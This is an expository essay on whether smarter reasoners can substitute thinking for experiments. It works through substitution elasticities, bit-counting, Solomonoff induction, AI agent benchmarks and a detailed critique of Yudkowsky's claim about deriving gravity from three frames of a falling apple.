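# Can greater intelligence make thinking a substitute for experiments?

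## What would it mean for thinking to replace an experiment?

Scientific research draws on thinking and data. Thinking includes forming hypotheses, working out what they imply, analysing results and deciding what to try next. Researchers get data by running experiments or by observing the world as it is. Nearly every discovery in the natural sciences has taken some of both, but the mix varies a lot. A theoretical physicist can work for years on a handful of measurements, while a company with a new drug may have little to do except wait for trial results.

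AI has made it a practical question whether thinking can make up for fewer experiments. AI systems that reason much better than any human scientist would still have to wait for cells to divide and for patients to get better or worse. How much they could achieve depends partly on how much of that waiting good thinking can avoid. The quality of thinking means how much a reasoner correctly concludes from given evidence, which is different from how fast it thinks or how many copies of it run. A thousand mediocre analysts can do a lot of thinking and still all make the same mistake.

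### Is a computer simulation an experiment?

According to *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017), an experiment requires someone to intervene on a system, observe that same system, and do both to learn how it reacts. Astronomers mostly just observe, but they still collect new data, so their observations also belong with the second input.

Computer simulations are hard to classify as either thinking or experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Scientists often talk about "in silico experiments", and some philosophers have taken the phrase literally, with some reason. People who run simulations vary the conditions, wait for an outcome and are often surprised by it.

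Beisbart argues that a cosmologist who simulates two merging galaxies neither touches nor observes a galaxy. The program and its inputs completely fix the result, so nothing that happens in real galaxies can change it. Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* that even when a simulation uses random numbers, the knowledge comes by inference from assumptions that somebody built in. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* instead proposes calling simulations "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of object, but even on that view they do not observe the right one. For counting inputs, a simulation is therefore thinking, since it yields no new observation of the world.

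A simulation can fully replace an experiment that is run only to find out what existing theory implies. John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, noted that scientists had to run many difficult experiments for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a good simulation of the solar system gives better planetary orbits than any experiment would. It can do so because the model behind it is already very good.

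Running more simulations doesn't necessarily reveal that the model is wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests AI agents on this problem. An agent has to measure the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material. It gets data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a separate budget for running a heat-flow simulator. In some tasks the simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. In one such task, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect, but its value for the conductivity was 12% too low. The clue to the error was a pattern in the small differences between the fit and the measurements, which the simulator could not have produced by itself.

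The "real" plate in this test is also a simulation, a finer one with richer physics. But the agent does not have the program and can learn about the plate only by measuring it, so for the agent those measurements are still observations. What counts as an observation therefore depends on what the reasoner already has.

### How easily does one input replace the other?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. A high value means a buyer switches readily from the more expensive input to the cheaper one.

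Two imaginary laboratories with equally good staff are looking for the best temperature at which to run a reaction. In the first, an experiment costs the same as a day of thinking, and the cheapest way to find the answer uses 40 experiments and 40 days of thinking. In the second, an experiment costs four times as much as a day of thinking, and the cheapest way uses 30 experiments and 60 days. The relative price of an experiment doubles twice between the first laboratory and the second, while the ratio of thinking to experiments doubles only once, from 1 to 2, so the elasticity of substitution is one half.

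If the elasticity stays at one half whatever the mix, these numbers have an uncomfortable implication. The second laboratory could cut its experiments below 30 by thinking for longer, but it could never get down to 20, even with unlimited time to think. An elasticity below 1 always implies a floor of this kind, and the word "complements" here means two inputs for which that is so. Other elasticities, starting from the same 40 and 40, give quite different laboratories:

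| Elasticity | Cheapest mix when an experiment costs four days of thinking | Can thinking do the whole job? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 experiments, 60 days | No, it always takes more than 20 experiments |
| 1 | 20 experiments, 80 days | Almost: any number above zero will do, given enough days |
| 2 | about 6 experiments, 102 days | Yes, in 160 days |

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a smarter scientist "needs less data" could mean any of three things.

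The most modest meaning is that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments for a given result. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives a small example from chemistry. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5 had to find the best reaction condition on a plate of 28 wells. Each time the agent asked about a well, a computer returned a stored measurement of it. These measurements were real, so they count as data. The agent typically found the best well around its seventh request, while picking at random would take 14 or 15 on average. But when it was allowed to measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st. These results come from one model on one plate, and the reduction in requests seems to have depended on the agent being short of measurements.

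A second claim is that a better reasoner learns more from each experiment. Weston and colleagues come close to testing this, because they allowed every agent four new experiments. For each property of the plate, each agent had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. When the simulator lacked some physics, the two best models' ranges contained the true value in 94% and 99% of cases, while the other seven models' ranges did so in only 20% to 62%. The agents designed their own experiments, so the gap reflects both better choices of what to measure and better analysis of the results.

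The same study shows why we should distinguish the quality of thinking from its quantity. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 62% to 93% when its reasoning setting was raised to the maximum, and its typical output grew from 3,500 tokens (fragments of words) to about 76,000. Qwen3.8, a smaller open model, wrote about 70,000 tokens per task but scored 38%.

The third claim is that the elasticity rises with the quality of thinking, so that thinking and experiments become easier to substitute for each other. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and ordinary evidence for those does not establish it. Suppose that the second laboratory hires better reasoners and now needs 24 experiments instead of 30, still with 60 days of thinking. Each day of thinking may now achieve what two days did before, with the elasticity still at one half. In that case the laboratory still needs at least 20 experiments,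 however long it thinks. But if the elasticity had risen from one half to 2, the laboratory would also need 24 experiments at 60 days, and it could do without experiments altogether by thinking for 160 days. The fall from 30 to 24 is consistent with both cases, so distinguishing them would require a trial in which the laboratory spent much longer thinking.

Learning more from each experiment has a distinct effect, which is to lower the floor without removing it. If the new staff learn twice as much from every experiment, the laboratory needs 15 experiments and the floor falls to 10, which is a large saving.

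### Priors and bits

A reasoner could need fewer experiments if its prior already favors the true hypothesis. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. A bit of evidence is an observation that rules out hypotheses holding half of the remaining probability. Singling out one of 1,024 equally probable hypotheses takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. A reasoner whose prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of one quarter needs only two bits.

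So thinking can save experiments by improving the prior, for instance when somebody notices that an old result already rules out most of the candidates. It can also save them by picking observations that carry more evidence. In the essay *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky states the limit on this second route, which is that one more bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. This limit applies to the average over possible answers, so a single answer can remove more. For example, if only one of the 1,024 hypotheses would pass a yes-or-no test, a "yes" settles the matter, but the answer will almost always be "no", and the test is worth about a hundredth of a bit on average.

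### The range of opinion

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published an essay called *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He used the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly disputed the idea that a machine smarter than humans would quickly cure ageing and solve every other technical problem. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature does not contain enough data. Similarly, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In his view simulations do not remove this limit, because someone has to check them against real cells and atoms, which run at their own pace.

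Kelly makes two separate complaints, that the data are missing and that experiments are slow. He grants that a very capable AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask, and rules out only instant results.

The main reply, *Think Twice* (2013), addresses both complaints. Against the first, it argues that a more intelligent agent needs less information to reach a conclusion, and might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find. It gives no example of this from science. Its nearest example is a portrait of Napoleon only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of data, which half of the people in one study recognised. This is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one person out of eight billion takes only about 33 bits, and those who recognised Napoleon must have had a strong prior from earlier data about what he looked like.

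In reply to the second complaint, *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Choosing well replaces some experiments with thinking. Running experiments faster or in parallel produces more of them, which answers Kelly's point about calendar time well but concedes the point about data. *Think Twice* also accepts that models will need physical checks.

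Reed (2026) gives a more recent version of the missing-data objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. AI developers often hope for better "sample efficiency", meaning that a system learns more from each example. Reed replies that for most tasks of economic interest the relevant data do not exist, so learning more from each example would not help. Some of the data cannot exist until somebody acts, because they consist of how customers and rivals respond. This is a strong argument against reasoning without any data, but it has less force against an AI system that collects a little data and learns a great deal from it. Reed considers that possibility but doubts it, because developers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

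Yudkowsky, at the other end of the range, holds that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He and Kelly could both be right, since a reasoner might need a hundredth of the data humans need and still require a collider.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to find a position between instant transformation and no great effect. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning how much an extra unit adds when the other inputs stay as they are. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei wants to know what plays the part of the planes when intelligence is plentiful. The essay offers a list, which it calls a guess:

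- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at a fixed rate and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones;
- the need for data, for which the example is again particle physics, with many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, where even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly;
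- constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Only the second item is a shortage of data. The first makes data slow to arrive, and the other three can hold a project back even when the data are in. Amodei nonetheless thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high, partly because some discoveries came long after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. *Think Twice* makes a similar point with glass lenses, which existed for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. Cases like these suggest that thinking was sometimes scarcer than data. They are weaker evidence that thinking alone would have been enough,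 because biologists also ran many experiments on CRISPR during those 25 years.

Amodei also expects the balance to change over time. In the short run, the other factors severely limit what intelligence can do. In the long run, Amodei expects that intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, though some never go away and physical laws are absolute. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, build a bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. In all of these examples somebody still runs an experiment, but it is faster or can measure new things. That would speed science up even if the elasticity between thinking and data never rose. In the example of the two laboratories, experiments would take less time and fewer resources, so a laboratory would normally run more of them for each day it spends thinking.

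## How much could an ideal reasoner learn from very little data?

Yudkowsky makes a bolder case for thinking than Amodei does. His 2008 essay *That Alien Message* argues that scientists could learn vastly more from the observations they already have.

In the essay's parable, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and people on Earth read the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The flickering stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. The average IQ in this world is 140 and Einsteins are common, and almost all of Earth's talent goes to work on the string. People soon notice that it falls into groups of 32 bits, that neighbouring groups resemble each other, and that the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. Two kinds of theory survive years of argument. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional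 space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predict. The third grid forces a major change to the equations of motion, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

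The people in the story also guard against fooling themselves by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

Yudkowsky then makes the essay's best-known claim, that a superintelligence that updates its probabilities perfectly on evidence, with only a webcam to look through, would invent general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third frame of a falling apple. He claims only that the machine would be considering the theory, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps one it judged less likely than Newton's.

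The case for these claims depends on an argument about counting bits. The story is not evidence for them, because its author decided that the physicists would succeed.

### Counting the bits

As described earlier, one bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky argues that this limit is extremely generous, although people tend to cite such limits to show that data run out. Repeated halving is so fast that just 4,000 bits can pick out one hypothesis from 2^4000, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

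The laws of physics can be written down briefly. One way to measure a theory's length is to write it as a computer program and count the bits. Hutter (2009) guessed in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest possible version might need a tenth of that. That is 16,000 to 160,000 bits for nearly all of known physics. General relativity alone might take a few thousand bits.

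By contrast, even a 640 by 480 pixel webcam picture, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 7,372,800 bits.

Suppose a theory takes 4,000 bits to write, and the reasoner halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of length. The theory then starts with a probability of about 2^−4000. If each bit of evidence doubled its odds against all its rivals combined, 4,000 bits would bring the odds to about even, and ten more would raise them to about 1,000 to 1. A single webcam picture has over 1,800 times as many bits as those 4,010. Even Hutter's 160,000 bits would be only about 2% of the picture's total.

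The arithmetic is right, but it describes the best case. A bit favours general relativity over Newton's theory only if the two theories predict it differently. If Newton's theory takes 1,000 fewer bits to write, it starts out 2^1000 times as probable, and it stays that far ahead for any number of pixels as long as both theories fit the frames equally well. So unless the video contains evidence that distinguishes the theories, "under direct consideration" could mean only that the reasoner has written general relativity down and kept it, not that it gives the theory a serious probability. Writing a theory down and keeping it needs very little data. As Yudkowsky notes, Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

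Humans would have to learn very little from each observation to be as wasteful as Yudkowsky thinks. A reader's comment under *That Alien Message* compares someone who eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses at each observation with someone who eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 observations and the second about 72. Someone who needed a hundred times as many observations as the first would be eliminating only about 0.7% each time. It's possible that people are this inefficient, and an untrained person watching apples fall may do worse, but the theoretical limit can't establish how people actually reason.

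### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. To predict the next bit of a sequence, Solomonoff induction does the following:

1. Consider every possible computer program.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits.
3. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far. If a program only states probabilities, reduce its weight according to how improbable it made the data.
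4. Average the predictions of the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights.

For example, suppose the data are 1,000 alternating zeros and ones. One program alternates forever. Another alternates for exactly 1,000 bits and then prints only zeros, so it might need 20 more bits of instructions than the first. Both fit the data perfectly, but the second has about a millionth of the first's weight, so the method predicts that the alternation will continue.

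Solomonoff later proved a limit on the method's errors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it as follows. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. Let P be the true probability that the next bit is 0, given everything so far, and let M be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. Then, over an endless sequence of predictions,

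expected total of (P − M)² ≤ k × (ln 2)/2 + a constant.

Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35, the total squared error for a process with a 4,000-bit program is at most about 1,386, leaving aside the constant. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the method should make at most about 5,500 errors of that size, however many predictions it makes. It should miss by at least 0.1 no more than about 139,000 times, while a single webcam picture involves more than seven million predictions.

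Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) outline the proof, which is quite simple, in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. The true process is one of the programs in the average, with a weight of about 2^−k, so the average gives any data at least about 2^−k times the probability that the true process gives them. On a logarithmic scale, the probability from Solomonoff induction is therefore at most about k bits below the true probability, however long the sequence. This shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls on the individual predictions, and a standard inequality turns each expected shortfall into a limit on the squared error.

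This result applies to any process that a computer program can generate, and the reasoner needs no prior knowledge of the subject. The total error depends only on how complex the process is.

### What the bound leaves open

The number k covers the whole process that produces the reasoner's observations, which is usually far more complex than the law the reasoner hopes to find. Hutter lists what a complete theory of someone's observations must contain: initial conditions, the rule by which the world changes, the observer's location, random noise, and the limits of the observer's perception. Specifying the location takes surprisingly few bits. Hutter estimates 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among its planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. But a program that accounts for a webcam picture also has to describe the apple, the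 room, the lighting and the lens, which could easily take more than 4,000 bits.

Counting only the errors about the apple, and not those about the room, is a form of selective prediction, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied. Their example is a system that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but films are complicated, and Solomonoff's bound is small only if the rule and the films together are simple. They proved that when one counts only the bits that follow a rule, the sum of the errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. The sum of squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. For rules that sort items into two classes within a fixed running time, they reduced the bound to roughly the cube of the length. Neither bound is small enough to guarantee anything about a 4,000-bit rule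 after three frames of video. The real errors might be much smaller, since Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential bound is the best possible.

The bound also limits only the total error, and only on average. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, we can't infer anything useful from it about how accurate the predictions are at a particular time. The reasoner could predict an apple's fall almost perfectly and then be wrong about what happens when it hits the floor. This is a serious problem for replacing experiments with thinking, because people often run experiments to find out what happens under conditions that nobody has tried.

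Finally, a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can always start with a translator. This is why the bound includes a constant. The constant hardly matters after billions of observations, but after three frames it could determine which theory ranks first. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls finding a "natural" language the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

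### How much of a picture is evidence?

A seven-million-bit picture usually gives the reasoner fewer than seven million bits of new information, because neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same colour and frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* acknowledges that a redundant message cannot convey more information than a compressed version of it. The message in the story is also redundant, since its second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places.

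If a picture compresses to a hundredth of its size, about 74,000 bits remain, still 18 times the length of the 4,000-bit theory, so redundancy alone doesn't refute the argument. A bigger problem is that most of the remaining bits have nothing to do with gravity. Random noise in the camera's sensor hardly compresses at all, and many of the other bits describe the apple's skin or the wall behind it. Recording the apple's height in three frames, to the nearest of 480 rows of pixels, takes only about 27 bits.

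A standard theorem in learning theory shows both the strength and the weakness of the bit-counting argument. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, a rule that fits many examples and has a short description will probably work on new cases, because there are too few short rules for a bad one to fit so many examples by luck. For a rule of ℓ bits, the number of examples that guarantees this is

(ℓ × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

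where ε is the error rate that the learner will tolerate and δ is the chance of being misled. For a 4,000-bit rule, a 10% error rate and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled, about 27,800 examples are enough. Yudkowsky is right that short theories need surprisingly little data. But the theorem requires independent examples of the kind of case that the learner wants to predict, and the pixels in three frames are not 27,800 independent examples of falling.

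Defenders reply that a picture contains a lot of indirect evidence. One commenter on the essay suggested that a video of a falling rock could reveal the density of the air, the composition of the planet and the colours that the camera's makers can see. Each clue might be weak, but an ideal reasoner would combine them all. Another commenter objected that the reasoner would first have to know that planets, minerals and optics exist. Defenders answer that it could try every possible body of background knowledge and keep whichever explained the video best. In principle this works for any fact the video bears on, however slightly, but not for other facts. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. If you learn only that somebody has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will tell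 you the sex of the third.

### The cost of the search

Trying every possible body of knowledge takes unlimited computing power. No computer, however fast, could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all. Computers can approximate it, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that relying on approximations undermines the defence against another objection, that the choice of language is arbitrary. Defenders reply that the predictions converge in the long run whichever language is chosen. They can't give that reply and also rely on approximations, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

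The practical problem is worse, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length. This doubling is what makes a little evidence so powerful, but it also makes the right theory extremely hard to find by brute force. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would take about 40,000 years to get through all those of 100 bits. For 4,000 bits, there are about 10^1204 programs.

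Even a clever algorithm probably could not avoid the search in every case. A modern cipher can turn a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. Since a short program generates the stream, Solomonoff induction would predict it almost perfectly after a few thousand bits. Goldberg and colleagues show that an efficient method for predicting all sequences from short, fast programs would break this kind of cryptography. So if secure ciphers are possible, some sequences are predictable from very little data for an ideal reasoner but not for any feasible one.

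Nature may be much easier to figure out than a cipher, though. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky conceded that nobody has the computing power to try everything, but added that "intelligences can short-cut some pretty impossible-looking searches". Einstein, for example, didn't test 2^4000 programs. Software has also found provably shortest tours of tens of thousands of points, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* says that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, but that is true only of checking every route. Goldberg and colleagues similarly see no conflict between their results and the success of machine learning, because practical systems aren't guaranteed to learn everything that a small circuit can compute.

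The amount of searching required therefore rules out the ideal reasoner, but not one far better than any human. A shortcut through the search works only if the reasoner tries the right kinds of hypothesis first, though, and that preference is a prior that needs a source.

### Do inferences have to come in order?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also objects that a reasoner can't necessarily work out everything that follows from its data, so three frames might not be enough even if they did contain sufficient evidence for the law of gravity. Inferences build on earlier ones, just as people learn to multiply before they learn to raise numbers to powers. A reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. The paper concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction, and that any system starting from nothing will need a great deal of data and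 time.

The argument is convincing about time but much less so about data. A long chain of inferences requires a lot of computation, but each link doesn't necessarily require a new observation. One commenter cited AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go to a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It rediscovered centuries of human chess theory without seeing any human games. When another commenter asked whether a reasoner could play millions of games against itself, the author agreed but replied that this still counts as a lot of processing. That is true, but the author thereby concedes that the reasoner lacked computation rather than data.

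Other commenters defended Yudkowsky by reading the apple claim as a statement about an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. On that reading, the essay's claim about real thinkers is in the parable, where a whole civilisation spends decades on half a megabyte of data at a time. That claim is much easier to believe, but the people in the parable already have mathematics, physics and a lifetime of experience in their own world. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians would have invented calculus and the theory of projections even if they had never seen a moving ball or a three-dimensional space. That is plausible, since a proof needs no observations, but it is harder to say how long they would have taken to choose those parts of mathematics to develop, with no experience to suggest them.

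AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess, so it could generate as many games as it needed, with reliable results. A reasoner trying to infer the laws of physics from a falling apple can also simulate millions of worlds, but it doesn't yet know which laws the real world follows.

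## Could a video of a falling apple reveal the law of gravity?

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in detail and concluded that it is wrong, or at least misleading. Titotal reads Yudkowsky as claiming that three frames of a falling apple would make Newton's law of gravity one of the most likely hypotheses, and that one picture of an apple and one of some grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. *That Alien Message* can also be read as making a weaker claim, but the strong claim is the right one to test here because anyone who skips an experiment still needs to know which theory to rely on.

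### What three frames can show

titotal accepts that a good reasoner could get quite far with a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near the middle of the red patch move further than markings near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, the reasoner could guess that the patch is a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame would show that the apple is speeding up.

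An apple near the ground accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second. The apple then falls further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, by

9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres, or 1.1 cm.

Suppose also the reasoner can locate the apple in each frame with a random error of about 1 mm. The 1.1 cm comes from adding the first and third positions and subtracting the middle one twice, so its error is √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 mm. Three frames therefore give the acceleration to within about 22%. This requires knowing the scale, because an apple twice as big, twice as far away and accelerating twice as fast would look the same in the video.

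Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, though, because some parabola passes exactly through any three positions. Testing that takes a fourth frame. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, which summarises Yudkowsky's essay, makes the more modest claim that one or two frames would yield "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning constant acceleration. This is too optimistic, because two sharp frames give only a single speed, although motion blur might supply the missing information. But the claim isn't far off, since a second of video would make constant acceleration hard to miss, and more frames would add very little.

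### Rival explanations

Newton's law involves much more than constant acceleration. Under it, any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. titotal offers several alternatives that would produce the same frames: the camera could be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull everything down at the same rate, the pull could depend on an unseen property like electric charge, or objects could accelerate downwards by nature. None of these requires an enormous mass that the camera can't see.

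This is a case of underdetermination, in which several incompatible theories fit all the available observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. No amount of thinking about the $10 would show which combination the shopper bought, so someone would have to look in the bag.

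More data of the same kind may not help either. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. If the apple really falls a distance ½gt² in time t, where g is its acceleration, then

½gt² + A sin(30πt)

gives the same position at every frame of a 30-frame-a-second video, whatever the value of A. A million more frames at that rate would still allow the wobble, but one frame taken between two of the others would limit its size. Hardly anyone would believe in the wobble anyway, because it adds complexity and explains nothing. A preference for simplicity settles that case. It doesn't favour Newton's law over a uniform downward pull.

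Some defenders of Yudkowsky reply that geometry favours an inverse-square law, since a force that spreads out evenly in three dimensions weakens with the square of the distance. This is a good reason to prefer it to an inverse-cube law, but three frames of video contain no evidence that the force weakens with distance.

The video might even seem to count against Newton's law. Masses should attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move closer together. To keep the law, the reasoner must suppose that something below the frame is about 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple, with its centre millions of metres away. One reader replied that a sensible reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the frame, and that anyone who had thought of attracting masses could also think of planets. That seems right, and it means the reasoner could consider the correct theory,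 but it doesn't make that theory the leading candidate.

The apples attract each other extremely weakly. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, titotal gives an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, but this doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass. Doing so gives about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for each apple. Alone in empty space, they would meet after about 30 hours, not five days. Over three frames of video, each would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about seven billion times as much force as the other apple exerts.

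The curve of the blade of grass is similarly ambiguous. It depends on the blade's weight relative to its stiffness, so a heavy, stiff blade and a light, floppy one can bend identically. A reasoner who saw only a picture of the grass's outside could guess that something pulls it down, but couldn't work out its density or what holds it up.

The two pictures that titotal asked readers to study turned out to be computer-generated, and neither program contained Newtonian gravity or general relativity. Anyone who had "deduced" general relativity from them would have been right about the universe by luck. The pictures do provide some indirect evidence about the universe, because the artists modelled their work on real apples and grass, and because the universe must contain someone who makes pictures. But this evidence would only help a reasoner that already had a good idea of how artists work and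 what universes can contain them.

### Why more videos would not settle it

The theories do predict slightly different motions for the apple. The Earth's gravity weakens with height, by about 3 parts in 10 million over one metre, whereas a uniform pull would stay the same. So a precise enough measurement would, in principle, distinguish them.

A reasoner could try to get that precision by averaging many videos. Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they partly cancel, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. About 500 three-frame clips would bring the 22% error down to 1%. Bringing it down to 3 parts in 10 million would take

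(0.22 / 0.0000003)² ≈ 500 billion independent clips,

and the error would then be only as small as the effect, so a convincing result would need many more.

Better planning would greatly reduce this number. If each clip lasted a full second, with the same 1 mm error in each frame, we could determine the acceleration from one clip to about 0.05%. Two million of these clips would then give the same precision as 500 billion shorter ones.

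Systematic errors are a more serious problem. They push every measurement in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. If the lens makes objects near the top of the frame look a thousandth larger, it will do so in every clip. Air gets thinner with height, so it holds up a higher apple slightly less, and by a rough calculation this alone would hide about half of the weakening of gravity with height. titotal points out that two apples close together might also disturb the air in a way that draws them towards each other. This would look like gravity, and no number of videos of the same arrangement would separate the two effects. A reasoner that understood air could correct for this, but it would need to know the air's effect to better than one part in a billion.

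General relativity would be even harder to infer from the video. At the Earth's surface, its prediction differs from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, and detecting that difference would take about 10¹⁷ three-frame clips. Even then, a slightly heavier Earth would explain the difference equally well. The early evidence for the theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can account for (titotal's figure of 38 is too low), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

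Choosing a different observation can help far more than averaging. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and it accelerates towards the Earth about 3,600 times more slowly, as an inverse-square law predicts. A reasoner that knew the Moon's distance and orbital period could work this out without precise instruments, but it would have to get those figures from observations of the Moon.

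### What Cavendish's apparatus did

Astronomical observations did not show whether ordinary objects attract each other measurably. The English scientist Henry Cavendish measured that attraction in 1797 and 1798, using an apparatus devised by the geologist John Michell. A wooden rod about 1.8 metres long hung horizontally from a wire, with a 0.73 kg lead ball at each end. Two 158 kg lead balls hung about 22 cm from the small ones. The pull of the large balls turned the rod until the twisted wire pulled back equally hard. Cavendish calculated the wire's stiffness by timing the rod's swings.

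The force was about one fifty-millionth of a small ball's weight, too small to notice by weighing the ball. But the rod could turn only sideways, so the Earth's pull did not affect its position. The heavy balls made the force about 65,000 times as strong as the force between the two apples. The thin wire let this force turn the rod by about 0.16 degrees, which moved the ends by a few millimetres. Cavendish shut the apparatus in a wooden box inside a closed shed and watched it through telescopes to keep draughts and his own warmth from disturbing it.

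He also moved the heavy balls from one side of the rod to the other and compared the two readings. Anything that pushed the rod the same way in both positions, such as a slight twist in the wire, canceled out. An experiment can therefore remove a systematic error even when nobody knows its cause. A reasoner watching apples fall can't make this comparison, because it can't move the Earth to the other side of the apple. It can only list possible disturbances, and it may miss one.

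Cavendish's result depended on a lot of thinking. He and Michell already had Newton's law, so they could estimate how small the force would be and work out what kind of instrument they needed. But Cavendish wanted the density of the Earth, which he could not have calculated from Newton's law alone. He measured it as 5.45 times the density of water, about 1% below the modern value.

### Does the rest of the picture help?

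Some replies to titotal rely on indirect evidence elsewhere in the picture. Shadows show where the light comes from and how large its source is. Water drops on the apple bend light, and the lens slightly separates colours at the edges of objects. A reasoner might build a theory of light from these clues and then a theory of relativity, since Einstein's first theory of relativity grew out of the theory of light. This seems the most promising route from a photograph to relativity, and calculations about how apples attract each other don't affect it.

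The camera discards most of the information in the light. At each point it records three numbers, for red, green and blue, and infinitely many mixtures of wavelengths produce the same three numbers. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look identical to pure yellow. The video therefore again underdetermines what produced it. The colour fringes from the lens might recover part of what is missing, but an ordinary camera isn't sharp enough to show the fine dark lines in sunlight that helped physicists understand atoms. Yudkowsky's defenders sketch this route without carrying it out. A few frames could plausibly reveal the geometry of the scene and some basic optics, but there is little reason to think they contain enough information to derive relativity.

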